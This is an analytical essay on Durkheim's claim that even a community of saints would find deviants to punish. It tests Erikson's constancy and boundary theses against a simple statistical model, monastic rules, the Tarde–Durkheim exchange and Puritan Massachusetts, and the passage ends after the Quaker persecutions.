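# Durkheim's society of saints and the claim that every community keeps finding deviants

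## What the thesis says and which parts of it can be tested

A long-standing thesis in the sociology of crime holds that no community, however virtuous, runs out of people to punish. In *The Rules of Sociological Method*, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1895) asked his readers to imagine "a community of saints in an exemplary and perfect monastery". Its members would commit no ordinary crimes, he argued, but small faults would scandalise them as much as ordinary crimes scandalise everyone else. In *Wayward Puritans*, the American sociologist Kai Erikson (1966) studied a real case, the Puritans who settled Massachusetts Bay from 1630. They wanted churches made up of "visible saints", people who could show that God had chosen them for salvation. They also kept good court records, which include a ten-shilling fine for a woman who wore a silk hood.

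Durkheim (1858–1917) taught the first official sociology courses in France, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Émile Durkheim* ranks him with Karl Marx and Max Weber among the founders of the discipline. He wrote the *Rules* as a manual for the new science, and used crime as an illustration in a chapter on how to tell a normal social fact from a pathological one. His rule was to call a fact normal for a type of society, at a given stage of development, when it occurs in the average society of that type at that stage. Crime occurs in every society of every type, so by this rule it is normal, a conclusion that Durkheim admitted had disconcerted him for a long time.

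Erikson taught at Yale for decades and died on 10 November 2025, aged 94 (Brown, Edelstein and Kroll-Smith, *In Memoriam*). He thought that Durkheim's remarks on crime had become a classic without inspiring much empirical work, and he wanted to turn them into hypotheses that researchers could test in the archives. Massachusetts suited him because it was small, isolated and richly documented, but he did not aim to add to the history of New England. Erikson wrote that the plausibility of his approach would depend on how far it helped to explain other peoples at other times, so evidence from prisons or laboratories bears on his argument as directly as evidence from Puritan courts.

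### Crime and deviance as reactions

Durkheim defined crime in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893), two years before the *Rules*. He began from the *conscience collective* (translated as collective conscience or collective consciousness), by which he meant the "beliefs and sentiments common to average citizens of the same society". A crime is an act that offends strong and definite sentiments of this kind, and that people punish for that reason. The sentiment has to be strong because people disapprove of a great deal that they never punish. It also has to be definite, meaning that it attaches to a particular act, such as killing someone or omitting a rite. Durkheim observed that love of one's parents may be as strong as respect for property but is too vague to yield a precise rule, so the criminal law does not punish the undutiful son.

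Durkheim then argued that an act "is a crime because we reprove it", whereas most people suppose that they condemn an act because it is criminal. He could find no harm or injustice common to everything that societies have punished. The only thing those acts shared was the reaction to them. In the *Rules* he therefore took punishment as the outward sign by which an observer recognises crime, but added that punishment does not cause crime.

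Erikson's broader term, deviance, covers conduct that the people of a group find so dangerous, embarrassing or irritating that they bring special sanctions against whoever engages in it. These sanctions include prison sentences, excommunication and commitment to a mental hospital. On this view, deviance is a property "conferred upon that behavior" by other people. Erikson also stressed how selectively they confer it. Of two men who drink heavily, one may be called an alcoholic and the other not, depending partly on social class, past record and a show of remorse.

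The number of offenders a community counts depends both on how people behave and on the threshold, the point on a scale of conduct beyond which the community punishes. The same act may fall on one side of the threshold in Boston and on the other in London.

Durkheim's version is hard to test because it explains away offences that outrage hardly anyone, such as fishing out of season or overloading a vehicle on the public road. Durkheim said that the state embodies the collective conscience and draws enough authority from it to create offences of its own. If outrage confirms his definition of crime, and the state's authority accounts for every case without outrage, no punished act can count against the definition. Smith, in *Criminology and the Collective Consciousness of Society*, complains that Durkheim explained his central concept very poorly and failed to distinguish crime from punishment.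 Smith gives the example of Charlie Gilmore, whom a British court sentenced in 2011 to 16 months in prison for swinging on a flag at the Cenotaph, the country's foremost war memorial. By Smith's estimate, many people were outraged, a slight majority perhaps did not care, and a few rather admired him. This is Smith's impression, not a survey, but it is enough to show that a court can punish an act about which average citizens share no strong sentiment. A careful test would do better to leave the collective conscience aside and separately measure conduct, the threshold, and the number of people punished.

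### Four claims

Four different claims lie tangled together in the two books.

1. The necessity claim: no society is free of crime or deviance.
2. The redefinition claim: when conduct improves, standards tighten, so that people come to treat lesser faults as serious ones.
3. The constancy claim, also called the constant-deviance thesis: the amount of deviance a community recognises stays about the same over time.
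4. The boundary claim: by confronting deviants publicly, a community shows its members what it is and where its limits lie.

Durkheim held the strongest form of the necessity claim. He wrote that a society entirely without crime was "completely impossible", because heredity, surroundings and social influences differ from one person to the next, and some of the resulting differences will always strike other people as criminal. One community that had the power to punish, and punished nobody for a generation, would refute him. A defender could still object that the community was too small or too short-lived, or that it left punishment to the courts of a larger state, so anyone running the test should settle size and duration beforehand. Another, less respectable defence draws on a passage in the 1982 English edition of *The Rules of Sociological Method*, where Durkheim argues that a people with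 no system of repression would lack the moral homogeneity a society needs to exist. Taken strictly, this means that a group that punishes nobody is not a society, which makes the necessity claim true by definition.

The redefinition claim is also Durkheim's, and Erikson adopted it. Durkheim's historical example was that lawmakers added acts such as slander and deception to the penal code as respect for the individual grew and violence against persons became rarer. To test the claim, a researcher needs a measure of conduct that does not come from the courts, since court figures already depend on what counts as an offence. If that measure shows a clear improvement but people still tolerate the same small faults, the claim has failed in that case, and it has failed more badly if they have become more lenient.

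The constancy claim is Erikson's, and he based it largely on logistics. He argued that a community can deal with only as much deviance as its police, courts, prison cells, hospital beds and psychiatrists can handle. He proposed "a kind of inverted Parkinson's law". Parkinson's law is the joke that work expands to fill the time available. In Erikson's version, a community widens or narrows its definition of deviance until the cases fill the available places. He noted that when a mental hospital's waiting list grows too long, the staff discharge patients faster, and when it grows too short, they ask local practitioners for more referrals.

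A large and lasting change in the share of its members that a community punishes would count against constancy. Erikson wrote only that the amount of deviance should remain "fairly constant", so it is hard to say how large the change would have to be. His opening argument also left open whether to count persons or offences, and in the Massachusetts county he studied, the number of offenders held steady while the number of convictions rose and fell.

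The apparatus of control can itself grow. If a state doubles its prisons and then fills them, the result fits the inverted Parkinson's law but contradicts the constancy claim. Erikson derived the constancy claim from the law by assuming that communities put about the same effort into control each year, and that assumption needs its own evidence. He called the idea a "highly speculative hypothesis" and said that his aim was to see whether it made sense of the records, not to "test" it.

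Durkheim and Erikson both made the boundary claim, but they emphasised different things. Durkheim, in 1893, described how a scandal in a small town brings people together in shared indignation, and he was interested in the resulting solidarity. Erikson added an argument about information. Most people know roughly where sharp business practice becomes theft, though few have read the statute, and he thought they had learned this from publicised cases. He conceded that wars, religious rituals and pageants can also mark a group's limits, so a community that knows its rules but holds few trials does not refute him outright. It would be better evidence against him if onlookers understood a rule no better after a public trial than before it. Erikson also expected a wave of punishment in what might be called a boundary crisis, a period when a community is unsure of its identity or limits. If either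 occurred without the other, that would count against him, provided that historians date the crisis using evidence other than the wave itself.

### How one claim can hold while another fails

A small calculation shows how far apart these claims are. Take a town of 10,000 people and score each person's worst act in a year for its gravity. Let the scores follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the town punish everyone who scores above a threshold *t*. The share of people it punishes is then

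1 − Φ((*t* − *m*)/*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m* = 0, *s* = 1 and *t* = 2, the town punishes about 228 people a year. Now let conduct improve, so that *m* falls to −1 while the spread stays the same.

| What the town does | New threshold | People punished |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its standards alone | 2 | about 13 |
| Tightens them somewhat | 1.5 | about 62 |
| Tightens them by exactly as much as conduct improved | 1 | about 228 |

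In the middle row the redefinition claim is true, because the town punishes acts it used to ignore, but the number of people punished has dropped by nearly three quarters. Redefinition determines only the direction in which the threshold for punishment moves. Constancy requires it to move by a particular amount, and Durkheim's reasoning about saints gives no reason to expect that amount. Constancy can also hold without redefinition, in a town where neither conduct nor standards change. The necessity claim holds in all three rows, and would hold even if the town punished only one person. The boundary claim doesn't require constancy either, since one well-attended trial might teach the town as much as two hundred obscure ones.

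Durkheim's own figures rule out reading him as claiming that the amount of crime stays constant. In the *Rules* he reported that crime had increased everywhere since the start of the nineteenth century and had roughly quadrupled in France, a rise of about 300 per cent. He cited the increase as evidence that crime was not dying out as societies advanced. He called the existence of crime normal, up to some level proper to each type of society. He considered crime above that level pathological, and in a later note he said that the nineteenth-century rise probably was. He also thought a steep fall might be a sign of trouble, noting that assaults are at their lowest in times of scarcity. These remarks do give each type of society a resting level, which is perhaps why readers came to credit him with the constancy claim, but a crime rate that can quadruple within a century is hardly constant. He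 did think crime useful, because a morality strong enough to stop every criminal would also stop every reformer, but that does not imply a fixed quantity of crime.

### Being the worst and being punished

In *Wayward Puritans*, Erikson moves within a page or so from the claim that communities redefine deviance to the claim that the amount of deviance stays constant. At any given time, he writes, a community regards its "worst" people as criminals and its "sickest" as patients, however serious their condition might look by some universal standard. He quotes Durkheim on the saints in support. He then extends the idea to change over time. If a community banished or executed its most marginal members, he argues, either new offenders would take their places or the authorities would take an interest in conduct they had previously let pass.

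Wherever people differ in their conduct, somebody behaves worst. This part of the thesis is true by logic alone, so no observation could count against it, and it doesn't imply that anyone will be punished. The substantive claim is that the others will impose special sanctions on this person. To do so, they must notice the fault, mind it enough to act, have the power to punish, and be unwilling to settle for a reproach. Durkheim made the power to punish a condition, since his saints treat small faults as crimes only if their community is able to judge and punish. He also recognized a wide range of conduct that people censure without punishing. In his example, the thief goes to court while the man who merely misappropriates property gets a bad name, and when moral feeling sharpens, only "some" of these lesser faults become crimes. The worst-behaved saint might therefore never do anything that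 the community punishes.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a special sanction, and a researcher has to decide this before looking. If a raised eyebrow counts, the claim reduces to the arithmetical point that someone always behaves worst, because that person can expect at least a raised eyebrow in any group. Erikson's remark about the sick has the same gap, since the least healthy person in a thriving village does not need a hospital bed. Erikson could reply that doctors will find patients to fill empty beds, and he may well be right, but that gives no reason to expect patients in a village that never built a hospital.

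## Durkheim's monastery of saints

Durkheim argued that whatever rids a community of serious crime also makes it punish faults that it used to let pass, so his case rests on more than the fact that somebody always behaves worst. The argument comes from the third chapter of the *Rules*, which he first published in 1894 as an article in the *Revue philosophique*. He had classed crime as normal because every known society has it, but his method also called for confirming that a widespread fact is normal by showing that it follows from the general conditions of social life. He used the monastery example as part of that check, hoping to show that no society could be without crime, not merely that none had been so far.

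### The argument, step by step

The reasoning in the *Rules* runs as follows.

1. For a crime to disappear, every single person would have to hold the shared sentiment that it offends, strongly enough to overcome whatever pulls the other way.
2. The people who still commit the crime can draw this extra strength of feeling only from the community around them. For murderers to disappear, horror of bloodshed has to grow in the parts of society that produce murderers, and for that it has to grow everywhere. The absence of murder then adds to the horror, because people have more respect for a sentiment that nobody violates.
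3. Weak sentiments are milder forms of strong ones. The feeling against misappropriation, for instance, is a fainter version of the feeling against theft.
4. Weak sentiments therefore grow along with strong ones. If respect for property became strong enough to extinguish the wish to steal, people would also make a crime of the dishonest contract, which in Durkheim's day brought only public censure or a civil suit.
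5. At the end of this process stands the monastery, where ordinary crime is unknown and small faults cause the scandal that crime causes elsewhere.

Durkheim saw the same pattern in individuals. He wrote that a thoroughly honourable man judges his own slightest failings as severely as most people judge real crimes.

Durkheim himself raised the objection that if the feeling against theft can grow until nobody steals, the feeling against unfair contracts could grow until nobody makes one, and so on down to the smallest discourtesy. He replied that this would require everyone to have the same conscience, which differences of body, heredity and surroundings rule out even among peoples with very little individuality. A community that has reduced these differences will also have become more sensitive to them, so it will treat some of them as criminal.

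### Where the steps are weak

The second step assumes that only moral feeling keeps people from crime. But people may also refrain from murder because the police usually catch murderers, or because they have no weapon to hand. Durkheim himself attributed the drop in assaults during times of scarcity to social disturbance, not to greater respect for persons. In his defence, his argument concerns the complete disappearance of a crime, which neither policing nor hunger has ever achieved. A community might still come close by such means, and his reasoning gives no grounds to expect that it would then tighten its standards.

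He also gave no evidence that a feeling must grow everywhere to grow among the worst offenders. The earlier town of 10,000 people, with a mean score of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2, punishes about 228 people a year. If the standard deviation halves and the mean stays the same, the share above the threshold falls to 1 − Φ(4), or about 0.00003, and the town punishes about one person every three years. Serious crime nearly disappears, though the average citizen behaves as before. Since Durkheim tied the community's reaction to the feelings of average citizens, he would have no reason to expect this town to become stricter. Schooling or charity that worked mainly on the roughest families would have a similar effect.

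The link between weak and strong sentiments is more plausible, at least where two acts offend the same feeling to different degrees, as theft and misappropriation do. It does not hold for acts that offend different feelings, because those feelings can move in opposite directions. Durkheim held that religious belief was weakening as societies developed, while respect for the individual was growing. On his account, then, a society might become stricter about insults and more relaxed about blasphemy over the same century.

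The claim that small faults will cause *the same* scandal is much stronger than the claim that people will mind them more. Durkheim repeated the stronger claim a page later, where, in an older English translation, the community gives slight deviations "the same gravity as formerly to crimes". Suppose the scandal an act causes equals *k* × *g*, where *g* is the act's gravity and *k* is the community's sensitivity. In an ordinary town with *k* = 1, a theft with a gravity of 10 causes a scandal of 10. If the worst fault left in the monastery has a gravity of 1, it will cause the same scandal only if *k* has risen to 10. But Durkheim's argument requires only that *k* rise far enough to overcome the temptation to steal in the most tempted person. That might take a doubling or a twentyfold increase, depending on the strength of the temptation, which is unrelated to the gravity of the remaining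 faults. If a doubling were enough, the monastery's worst fault would cause a scandal of 2, which is twice what the same fault would cause in the town and a fifth of what theft causes there.

The reply about bodies and surroundings has the same weakness. It gives good reason to think that consciences will always differ. But those differences will always lead to crime only if the community grows more sensitive as they shrink, however small they become, and Durkheim simply assumed that it would.

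### Is crime useful?

Durkheim went on to argue that crime is useful as well as unavoidable. He thought law and morality have to change when the conditions of life change, and that they can do so only if the feelings behind them are moderate. A society with no crime would need feelings more intense than any in history. Nobody would dare to challenge its morality, which would "petrify too easily into an immutable form". In his view, a society cannot leave room for idealists who are ahead of their time without also leaving room for criminals.

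This is an argument for moderate feelings, with crime as their side effect. Theft does not keep a morality flexible. If a town halved its thefts by fitting better locks, its citizens would be as free to question their morals as before.

Durkheim thought that some crimes also help society directly, by anticipating a later morality. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and Durkheim called his condemnation "entirely just". But Socrates's crime was independence of thought, which the Athenians needed because their traditions no longer suited the way they lived. Medieval heretics similarly helped to establish freedom of thought, which nobody could have done without first breaking the rules against it. The argument is a good one for dissidents, but it applies to few burglars. It also relies on hindsight, since a court that tries a heretic cannot know whether his views will prevail.

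Durkheim's petrification argument is hard to reconcile with his monastery example. He wrote that where crime exists, collective sentiments are flexible enough to take on a new form. Yet his saints have crimes of their own, and he gave them stronger sentiments than anyone else's. If rigid communities have crime just as relaxed ones do, its presence does not show whether a morality can change. Durkheim could answer that he meant serious crime by ordinary standards, and that only its absence is a sign of petrification. But then the saints have no crime in the sense that matters for his argument that crime is useful, so a society without crime in that sense is possible.

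Durkheim concluded from the usefulness of crime that a marked fall below the normal level should not be welcomed, because some social disturbance must lie behind it. His only example was scarcity. One example can hardly support so general a claim, and in his own monastery argument crime falls for a quite different reason, because moral feeling grows stronger. The long fall in crime since the 1990s provides a better test than any he had. Durkheim added that if crime is not a sickness, punishment cannot be its cure and must have some other function.

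Durkheim denied that any of this excused the criminal. He pointed out that people detest pain even though it is a normal and useful function of the body. In the preface to the book, he called the charge that he was justifying crime childish, since it is as normal for a society to punish crimes as to have them.

### Tarde's objections

Gabriel Tarde (1843–1904) made the charge anyway. He was then better known in France than Durkheim and had just taken charge of judicial statistics at the Ministry of Justice, from which he later supplied data for Durkheim's book on suicide. His article and Durkheim's answer both appeared in the *Revue philosophique* in 1895, and a Brazilian journal has published them together in Portuguese as Tarde and Durkheim, *Crime e castigo*. Tonkonoff (2012) explains in *El Debate de Tarde y Durkheim en Torno a la Cuestión Criminal* that Tarde agreed with Durkheim that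 a society's dominant values determine what counts as a crime there. But Tarde thought that crimes spread by imitation, as fashions and techniques do, and he saw nothing healthy in that.

Tarde doubted that people with no serious crimes to fight would become harsh about minor faults. He expected them to lose the habit of punishing. If somebody committed a grave offence, they would banish him instead of imposing the legal penalty, as honest card players throw out a cheat. Their courts would be even more lenient towards small faults. Only public opinion would become stricter, and Tarde asked what harm that would do.

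He thought that people relax where they feel safe. He wrote that men and women behave most freely with each other in the circles where they have least to fear, and gave England and America as examples. He also thought that businessmen who never encountered fraud would be slower to suspect it in a risky venture. But where an offence spreads at an alarming rate, he argued, honest people often end up reacting too harshly.

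These are impressions, and they don't fit Tarde's own France well. He reported that crime there had nearly tripled in fifty years, and complained in the same article that judges and juries had become far too lenient. Thefts that would have been punished by hanging 150 years earlier now brought a fine of sixteen francs. A backlash might have been coming, but Tarde did not point to one. Still, the mechanism he described is plausible, and Durkheim's argument doesn't account for it. People object to small liberties partly because these can lead to larger ones, so where the larger ones never happen, people can safely tolerate the small ones.

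Durkheim replied that Tarde had confused classing more acts as crimes with punishing crimes more harshly. Durkheim had claimed only that a stricter conscience would do the first. As sympathy for other people grows, slight injuries that once passed without comment begin to shock, and the community punishes them. But punishment also hurts somebody, so the same sympathy limits its severity. Durkheim confined this point to offences against the person. He did not say what would happen in a community whose gravest offences were against God or against a rule, where sympathy for other people would not limit punishment in this way.

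Durkheim and Tarde disagreed less about small faults than the tone of their two articles suggests. Both expected a community without serious crime to judge small faults more strictly. Durkheim expected some of this strictness to pass into the penal law, while Tarde expected it to remain a matter of opinion.

Durkheim and Tarde were further apart on whether crime could disappear at all. Durkheim complained that Tarde had answered his argument about differing consciences with a single sentence, which was that people had once thought slavery ineradicable too. Durkheim saw no connection, because slavery was not a crime. But he overlooked a better answer in the same article, where Tarde wrote that crime violates only the most elementary and least disputed moral rules. People could all come to obey those few rules and still differ about everything else, so a society without crime would not need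 uniform minds. Tarde thought a radical reform of the courts and prisons would be enough to end crime.

Durkheim could have replied that once everyone obeyed the elementary rules, the community would start treating breaches of some lesser rules as crimes. His whole case that a society without crime is impossible therefore depends on the claim that communities redefine crime in this way. If people sometimes continue to treat breaches of the lesser rules as minor, as Tarde expected, then human variety does not guarantee that there will be any crime.

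Tarde also read Durkheim as saying that crime and genius have a common source. Against this, he cited Candolle's finding that scientific genius came most often from strictly honest homes, and studies that found more drinking, idleness and madness in criminals' families than in honest ones, but no more genius. Durkheim wrote that this part of the discussion wearied him. He had claimed only that a society in which people differ will produce some geniuses and some criminals, and Tarde's evidence does not contradict that claim.

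Tarde also cited a more relevant fact, that crime in England had fallen by 10 to 12 per cent in ten years. He mockingly pitied the country for how ill it must be getting. Durkheim did not respond to this. He could have replied that the fall was too small to count as marked, but he never said how large a marked fall would have to be.

Tarde was also troubled by the question of what right society has to hate and punish criminals if they do it a service, even unwillingly. Durkheim answered that crime does real harm but punishment makes up for it, so the normal condition is crime and punishment together. He took the image of the two as an inseparable couple from Tarde, who had already objected that the crimes with the greatest influence on history went unpunished, such as the conquests of men who now have statues in public squares.

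Tarde also supposed that Durkheim valued crime because it keeps the public conscience from becoming too severe. Durkheim denied having said that severity was good or bad, and wrote that it depended on the society. Much tenderness towards individuals would have endangered early Rome, while too much reverence for religion would endanger free thought in modern Europe. He did believe that the force of every morality must be limited. If respect for life grew too strong, a nation could not go to war. Too strong a sense of individual dignity would make military discipline impossible, and too much pity for animals would end vivisection and hold back science. Some readers would consider one or two of these changes improvements, so calling a moral feeling excessive is not enough to show that it has become too strong.

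Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word *normal*. Tarde pointed out that every animal falls ill at some time, so disease is normal by Durkheim's rule. By the same rule, illiteracy was normal at the start of the century, when the average person could not read or write. Tarde preferred to define the normal as the highest state a being can reach, which for a society meant eliminating crime completely. Durkheim replied that people suffer from different illnesses, which cancel out in the average type and leave only a limited power of resistance. He did accept that a healthy society needs a certain death rate, because the old have to make way for the young, just as it needs a certain crime rate. Neither definition can settle what would happen in a community of saints.

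### Small faults in real monasteries

Tarde joked about cloisters that prescribe hair shirts and fasting for the most venial sins, but neither he nor Durkheim cited a monastic rule in the exchange. Several early rules survive, with their penalties. Benedict of Nursia wrote his in about 530, and from the early ninth century it was the standard for Western monasteries. The penal chapters of *The Rule of Benedict* (Saint Meinrad edition, with Kurt Stasiak and Harry Hagan) set out a careful procedure. The Irish abbot Columbanus, who founded monasteries in Gaul and Italy around 600, left a much rougher list of penalties in his *Communal Rule*, available in English on CELT, an online archive of Irish texts.

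Benedict distinguished light faults from grave ones and left the abbot to judge which was which. A monk guilty of a light fault was barred from the common table and ate about three hours after the others. He could not lead a psalm or recite a reading until he had made amends. A monk guilty of a grave fault was barred from the chapel too. He worked and ate alone, nobody was allowed to talk to him, and passers-by could not bless him or his food. Benedict called both penalties excommunication. If exclusion did not work, the abbot had the monk beaten, then asked the whole community to pray for him, and expelled him only if that failed too. Even then, a monk who promised to change could return, up to three times.

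Several small faults appear in both rules.

| Fault | Benedict | Columbanus |
|---|---|---|
| Coming late to prayers | Stands in the last place and does public penance | Fifty lashes |
| Spoiling a psalm | Humbles himself before everyone; heavier punishment if he does not | Six blows, even if the cause was a cough |
| Losing or breaking something | Owns up and makes amends; heavier punishment if someone else reports it | Lies face down through prayers if it was an accident; does penance or works to replace it if he was careless |
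| Treating something as his own | Two warnings, then punishment | Six blows for calling it his; a hundred, and loss of the thing, for keeping it |
| Disobedience | Two private warnings and a public rebuke, then exclusion | Two days on one loaf and water |

Columbanus also ordered six blows for smiling during prayers or failing to bless one's spoon, ten for cutting the table with a knife, and fifty for offering an excuse instead of an apology. A superior who dealt with minor faults at table could give no more than twenty-five blows at a time. The penalty for eating without a blessing is twelve blows in one passage and fifty in another. Early Medieval Monasticism's entry on *Columbanus, Regula coenobialis* records a shorter and a longer version of the text, so the rule may combine penalties from more than one period.

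Durkheim was right that people who aim at holiness will attach formal penalties to acts that ordinary courts would ignore. The monks punished some faults more severely than others, but this does not by itself count against him. He compared the monks' reaction to a small fault with ordinary people's reaction to a crime, and monks who magnified every fault equally would still punish grave faults more severely than light ones.

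Columbanus's writings allow a comparison close to the one Durkheim had in mind, because his *Penitential*, a separate list of penances, covers laymen as well as monks and often uses the same unit, days on bread and water. A layman who stole a sheep once or twice had to make good the loss and do penance for 120 days. A layman who shed blood in a brawl had to repair the damage and live on bread and water for forty days. For monks, Columbanus set two days for disobedience or for a quarrel that ended in anger, and seven for slandering the abbot. Ordinary disobedience by a monk thus drew a sixtieth of the penance for theft by a layman, far from the equal scandal Durkheim predicted. One monastic fault did carry the same penance as the brawl. A monk who told his immediate superior "You shall not judge my case" faced forty days on bread and water unless he lay down before the brethren and said he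 was sorry.

Benedict's milder penalties are even harder to reconcile with Durkheim's claim that minor faults would cause the same scandal among saints as crimes do elsewhere. A monk made to eat late or stand at the back of the choir does not face the reaction that a thief faces in town. Benedict even wanted the psalm at the start of the night office said slowly, so that stragglers had time to arrive before they counted as late.

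The *Penitential* supports Durkheim better where it sets penances for the same act by clerics and laymen. For murder, Columbanus gave a cleric ten years of penance and a layman three. A cleric did a year for shedding blood in a quarrel and a layman 40 days, and for stealing an animal a cleric did a year and a layman 120 days. The stricter community judged the act more severely, as Durkheim would expect. But a monk or cleric had also broken his vows, and Columbanus gave this as his reason in the case of a cleric who went back to his wife. Perjury is an exception, since a cleric did seven years for it, while a layman who perjured himself out of greed had to give away all his property and spend the rest of his life in a monastery.

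These lists also show that the monasteries were not communities of saints. Columbanus would not have set penances for monks and clerics who killed, stole and got drunk if he had thought such things unknown among them. Some of the monks' small offences also did not grow out of ordinary morality in the way Durkheim described. In his account, respect for other people's possessions becomes so strong that even sharp practice seems criminal. Benedict's monks had no possessions, and he called it a "most wicked vice" for one of them to keep a pen without the abbot's permission. He was defending common ownership, an ideal that the laity did not share and that greater respect for other people's property would not have produced.

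It is also doubtful that much scandal lay behind the penalties. Both founders described punishment as medicine, a theory Durkheim thought sociology had overturned. Benedict compared the abbot to a physician who tries ointments before he amputates, and let monks confess hidden sins in private. Columbanus explained why small sins mattered by quoting the scriptural warning that whoever neglects small things declines little by little. A superior who reasons this way may punish a cough without being shocked by it.

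Above all, a monastic rule gives the standards of one moment, while the redefinition claim is about how standards change. The monks accepted strict standards when they entered, so their strictness does not show that any monastery first became free of serious crime and then began punishing minor faults. The rules also prescribe penalties without recording how often anyone imposed them. Benedict and Columbanus had similar ideals but set very different penalties, so a community's holiness does not determine its threshold for punishment. Testing Durkheim's claim would require punishment records from the same house over several generations and independent evidence of how the monks behaved. Erikson, who applied the passage to the Puritans, at least had thirty years of court records to count, and experimenters can make bad cases rarer and see whether people's standards change.

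In the few places where Benedict compares his monks with earlier ones, he always judges his own to be worse. He wrote that the fathers recited all 150 psalms in a day, and he asked his lukewarm monks to do it in a week. He had read that monks should not drink wine at all, but since nobody could persuade the monks of his time of this, he allowed them a daily measure and asked them not to drink to excess. In both cases the standard changed with the monks' conduct, as we would expect from the redefinition claim, though here it became less strict.

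## Antinomians, Quakers and witches in Puritan Massachusetts

Erikson took up Durkheim's question of what a community of saints would punish and asked what such a community would learn by punishing. He began from the idea that every community has a place of its own, both a territory and a "way", a narrow range of conduct that its members keep to and think of as theirs. People could behave in far more ways than any one group allows, so children and newcomers have to find out where the group draws the line.

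### How a trial marks a limit

Erikson thought that people learn where their community's boundaries lie mainly by watching officials confront someone who has crossed them, as in a criminal trial, an excommunication hearing, a court-martial or a psychiatric case conference. Each one shows its audience a real act and the side of the boundary it fell on, which Erikson thought hard to convey by description alone. He noticed that governments stopped punishing people in the market square at about the time that newspapers spread, and that newspapers have given a great deal of space to crime ever since, though he allowed that the timing might be a coincidence.

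One trial does not permanently settle a community's limits, because leaders and neighbours change and each new generation has to learn the limits again. Erikson compared a boundary to a rule of common law, which stays meaningful only while people on the fringes keep testing it and officials keep defending it. He concluded that deviance, "in controlled quantities", may be an important condition of a stable society.

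He also expected deviants to resemble the people who punish them. A thief and his victim both value property, and a heretic and an inquisitor care about the same mysteries. A group that worries about a value will police it more strictly, and the worry tempts a few people to challenge it. Cotton Mather, a Boston minister, said witches had baptisms, suppers and officers much like those of a Congregational church. According to Literary Hub's *Mundane Evil*, people thought witches inverted every cherished ideal, from obedience to family love.

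Erikson therefore expected a boundary crisis to bring a crime wave, with the courts starting to handle different kinds of conduct. The crisis might begin with a shift of power inside the group or with a new adversary outside it. By a crime wave he meant a burst of publicity and alarm, whether or not more people were breaking the rules. A boundary crisis could also occur without a new boundary, if attention moved to another part of the old one. He thought this had happened in the United States after 1945, when communism replaced fascism as the enemy and the McCarthy investigations followed. These broad definitions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis much easier to satisfy.

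### The Antinomian controversy, 1636–1638

Puritans believed that God had chosen whom to save and that nobody could earn salvation by good conduct. They called this arrangement the covenant of grace. Under the earlier covenant of works, Adam could have won everlasting life for his descendants by obeying a single prohibition. The doctrine had political consequences in Massachusetts, where only church members could vote and ministers took the lead in judging who had truly received grace.

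Anne Hutchinson, a newcomer to Boston in her forties, held meetings at which as many as eighty people discussed the latest sermon. She claimed that only two ministers in the colony, John Cotton and her relative by marriage John Wheelwright, preached the covenant of grace. If she was right, the others had no right to judge anyone's soul. Nearly all of the Boston congregation sided with her, as did the 24-year-old governor, Henry Vane. Her opponents called her and her supporters Antinomians, an old name for heretics who believed that grace had freed them from the law.

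The magistrates acted against them in stages. Early in 1637 they convicted Wheelwright of contempt and sedition for a sermon about spiritual combat, but put off sentencing him. They moved that year's election from Boston to Cambridge, where John Winthrop defeated Vane. The General Court, the colony's legislature and highest court, then barred strangers from staying longer than three weeks without a magistrate's permission, to keep Hutchinson's party from bringing in reinforcements from England. That summer the ministers met for 24 days and listed 82 "unsafe opinions". In November the Court banished Hutchinson and Wheelwright, dismissed two of Boston's deputies, took the vote from eight other people and disarmed 75, of whom 58 lived in Boston. Its pretext was a petition that Wheelwright's supporters had sent in eight months earlier.

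At her trial Hutchinson kept asking which law she had broken, and Winthrop could not give her a clear answer. On the second day she announced that God had spoken to her directly. Orthodox ministers held that the age of revelation was over, so her claim gave the judges the heresy they had lacked. The court banished her, with two members voting against and one abstaining. When she asked why, Winthrop told her that "the court knows wherefore and is satisfied". The Boston church tried her again in March 1638. This time she began to concede that the ministers might be right, but they decided her repentance was insincere and excommunicated her for lying.

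Erikson attributed the conflict to a change in the Puritans' identity. In England they had been a party of protest and appealed to the private conscience, but in Massachusetts they governed and needed obedience. He argued that the settlers had no words for this change and announced it by banishing Hutchinson.

His own narrative makes this hard to accept in full. The ministers had just spent 24 days putting the limits of orthodoxy into words, but the public seems to have learned little about those limits from the dispute. Winthrop thought that few people could see where the two parties differed, and Cotton Mather wrote sixty years later that multitudes on both sides never understood it "to their dying hour". Settlers could hardly have missed, though, that it was dangerous to call the ministers unfit. They could learn from this who held power without understanding the theology.

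### The Quakers, 1656–1665

By the 1650s Winthrop and Cotton were dead and immigration had almost stopped. The Puritans had won the civil war in England, but Oliver Cromwell's followers had come to accept religious toleration, which the colony's leaders detested. The settlers had crossed an ocean to set an example to a world that was no longer interested. Borrowing an image from the historian Perry Miller, Erikson compared them to an actor who strides on stage and finds the theatre empty. He thought refusing toleration was almost the only thing that still set Massachusetts apart.

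In 1656 two Quaker women sailed into Boston. Officers arrested them before they could leave the ship, searched their bodies for marks of witchcraft and burned their books. The colony had no law against Quakers yet, but the General Court soon passed several.

| Year | Whom the law covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1656 | Anyone who reviled magistrates or ministers "as is usual with the Quakers" | Whipping or a fine of five pounds |
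| 1657 | Quakers who came back after an earlier punishment, and local converts | An ear for a man's first offence and the other for his second; whipping for a woman; for either, a hot iron through the tongue for the third |
| 1658 | Anyone guilty of Quaker disorders | Banishment, with death for returning |
| 1661 | Wandering "vagabonds" | Whipping behind a cart from town to town until out of the colony |

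The colony cut an ear off each of three Quakers. One missionary, William Brend, reportedly took 117 blows from a corded whip. In 1659 the colony hanged William Robinson and Marmaduke Stevenson, with a hundred soldiers guarding the procession. Mary Dyer, once a loyal follower of Hutchinson, stood on the scaffold with them until the magistrates reprieved her. She came back, and they hanged her in 1660. They hanged William Leddra in 1661, when about 27 more people were in the Boston jail. Late that year Charles II forbade the colony to whip or execute Quakers. Constables went on whipping some of them as vagabonds, but the campaign faded. In 1665, on the king's orders, the General Court repealed the laws that limited the vote to church members.

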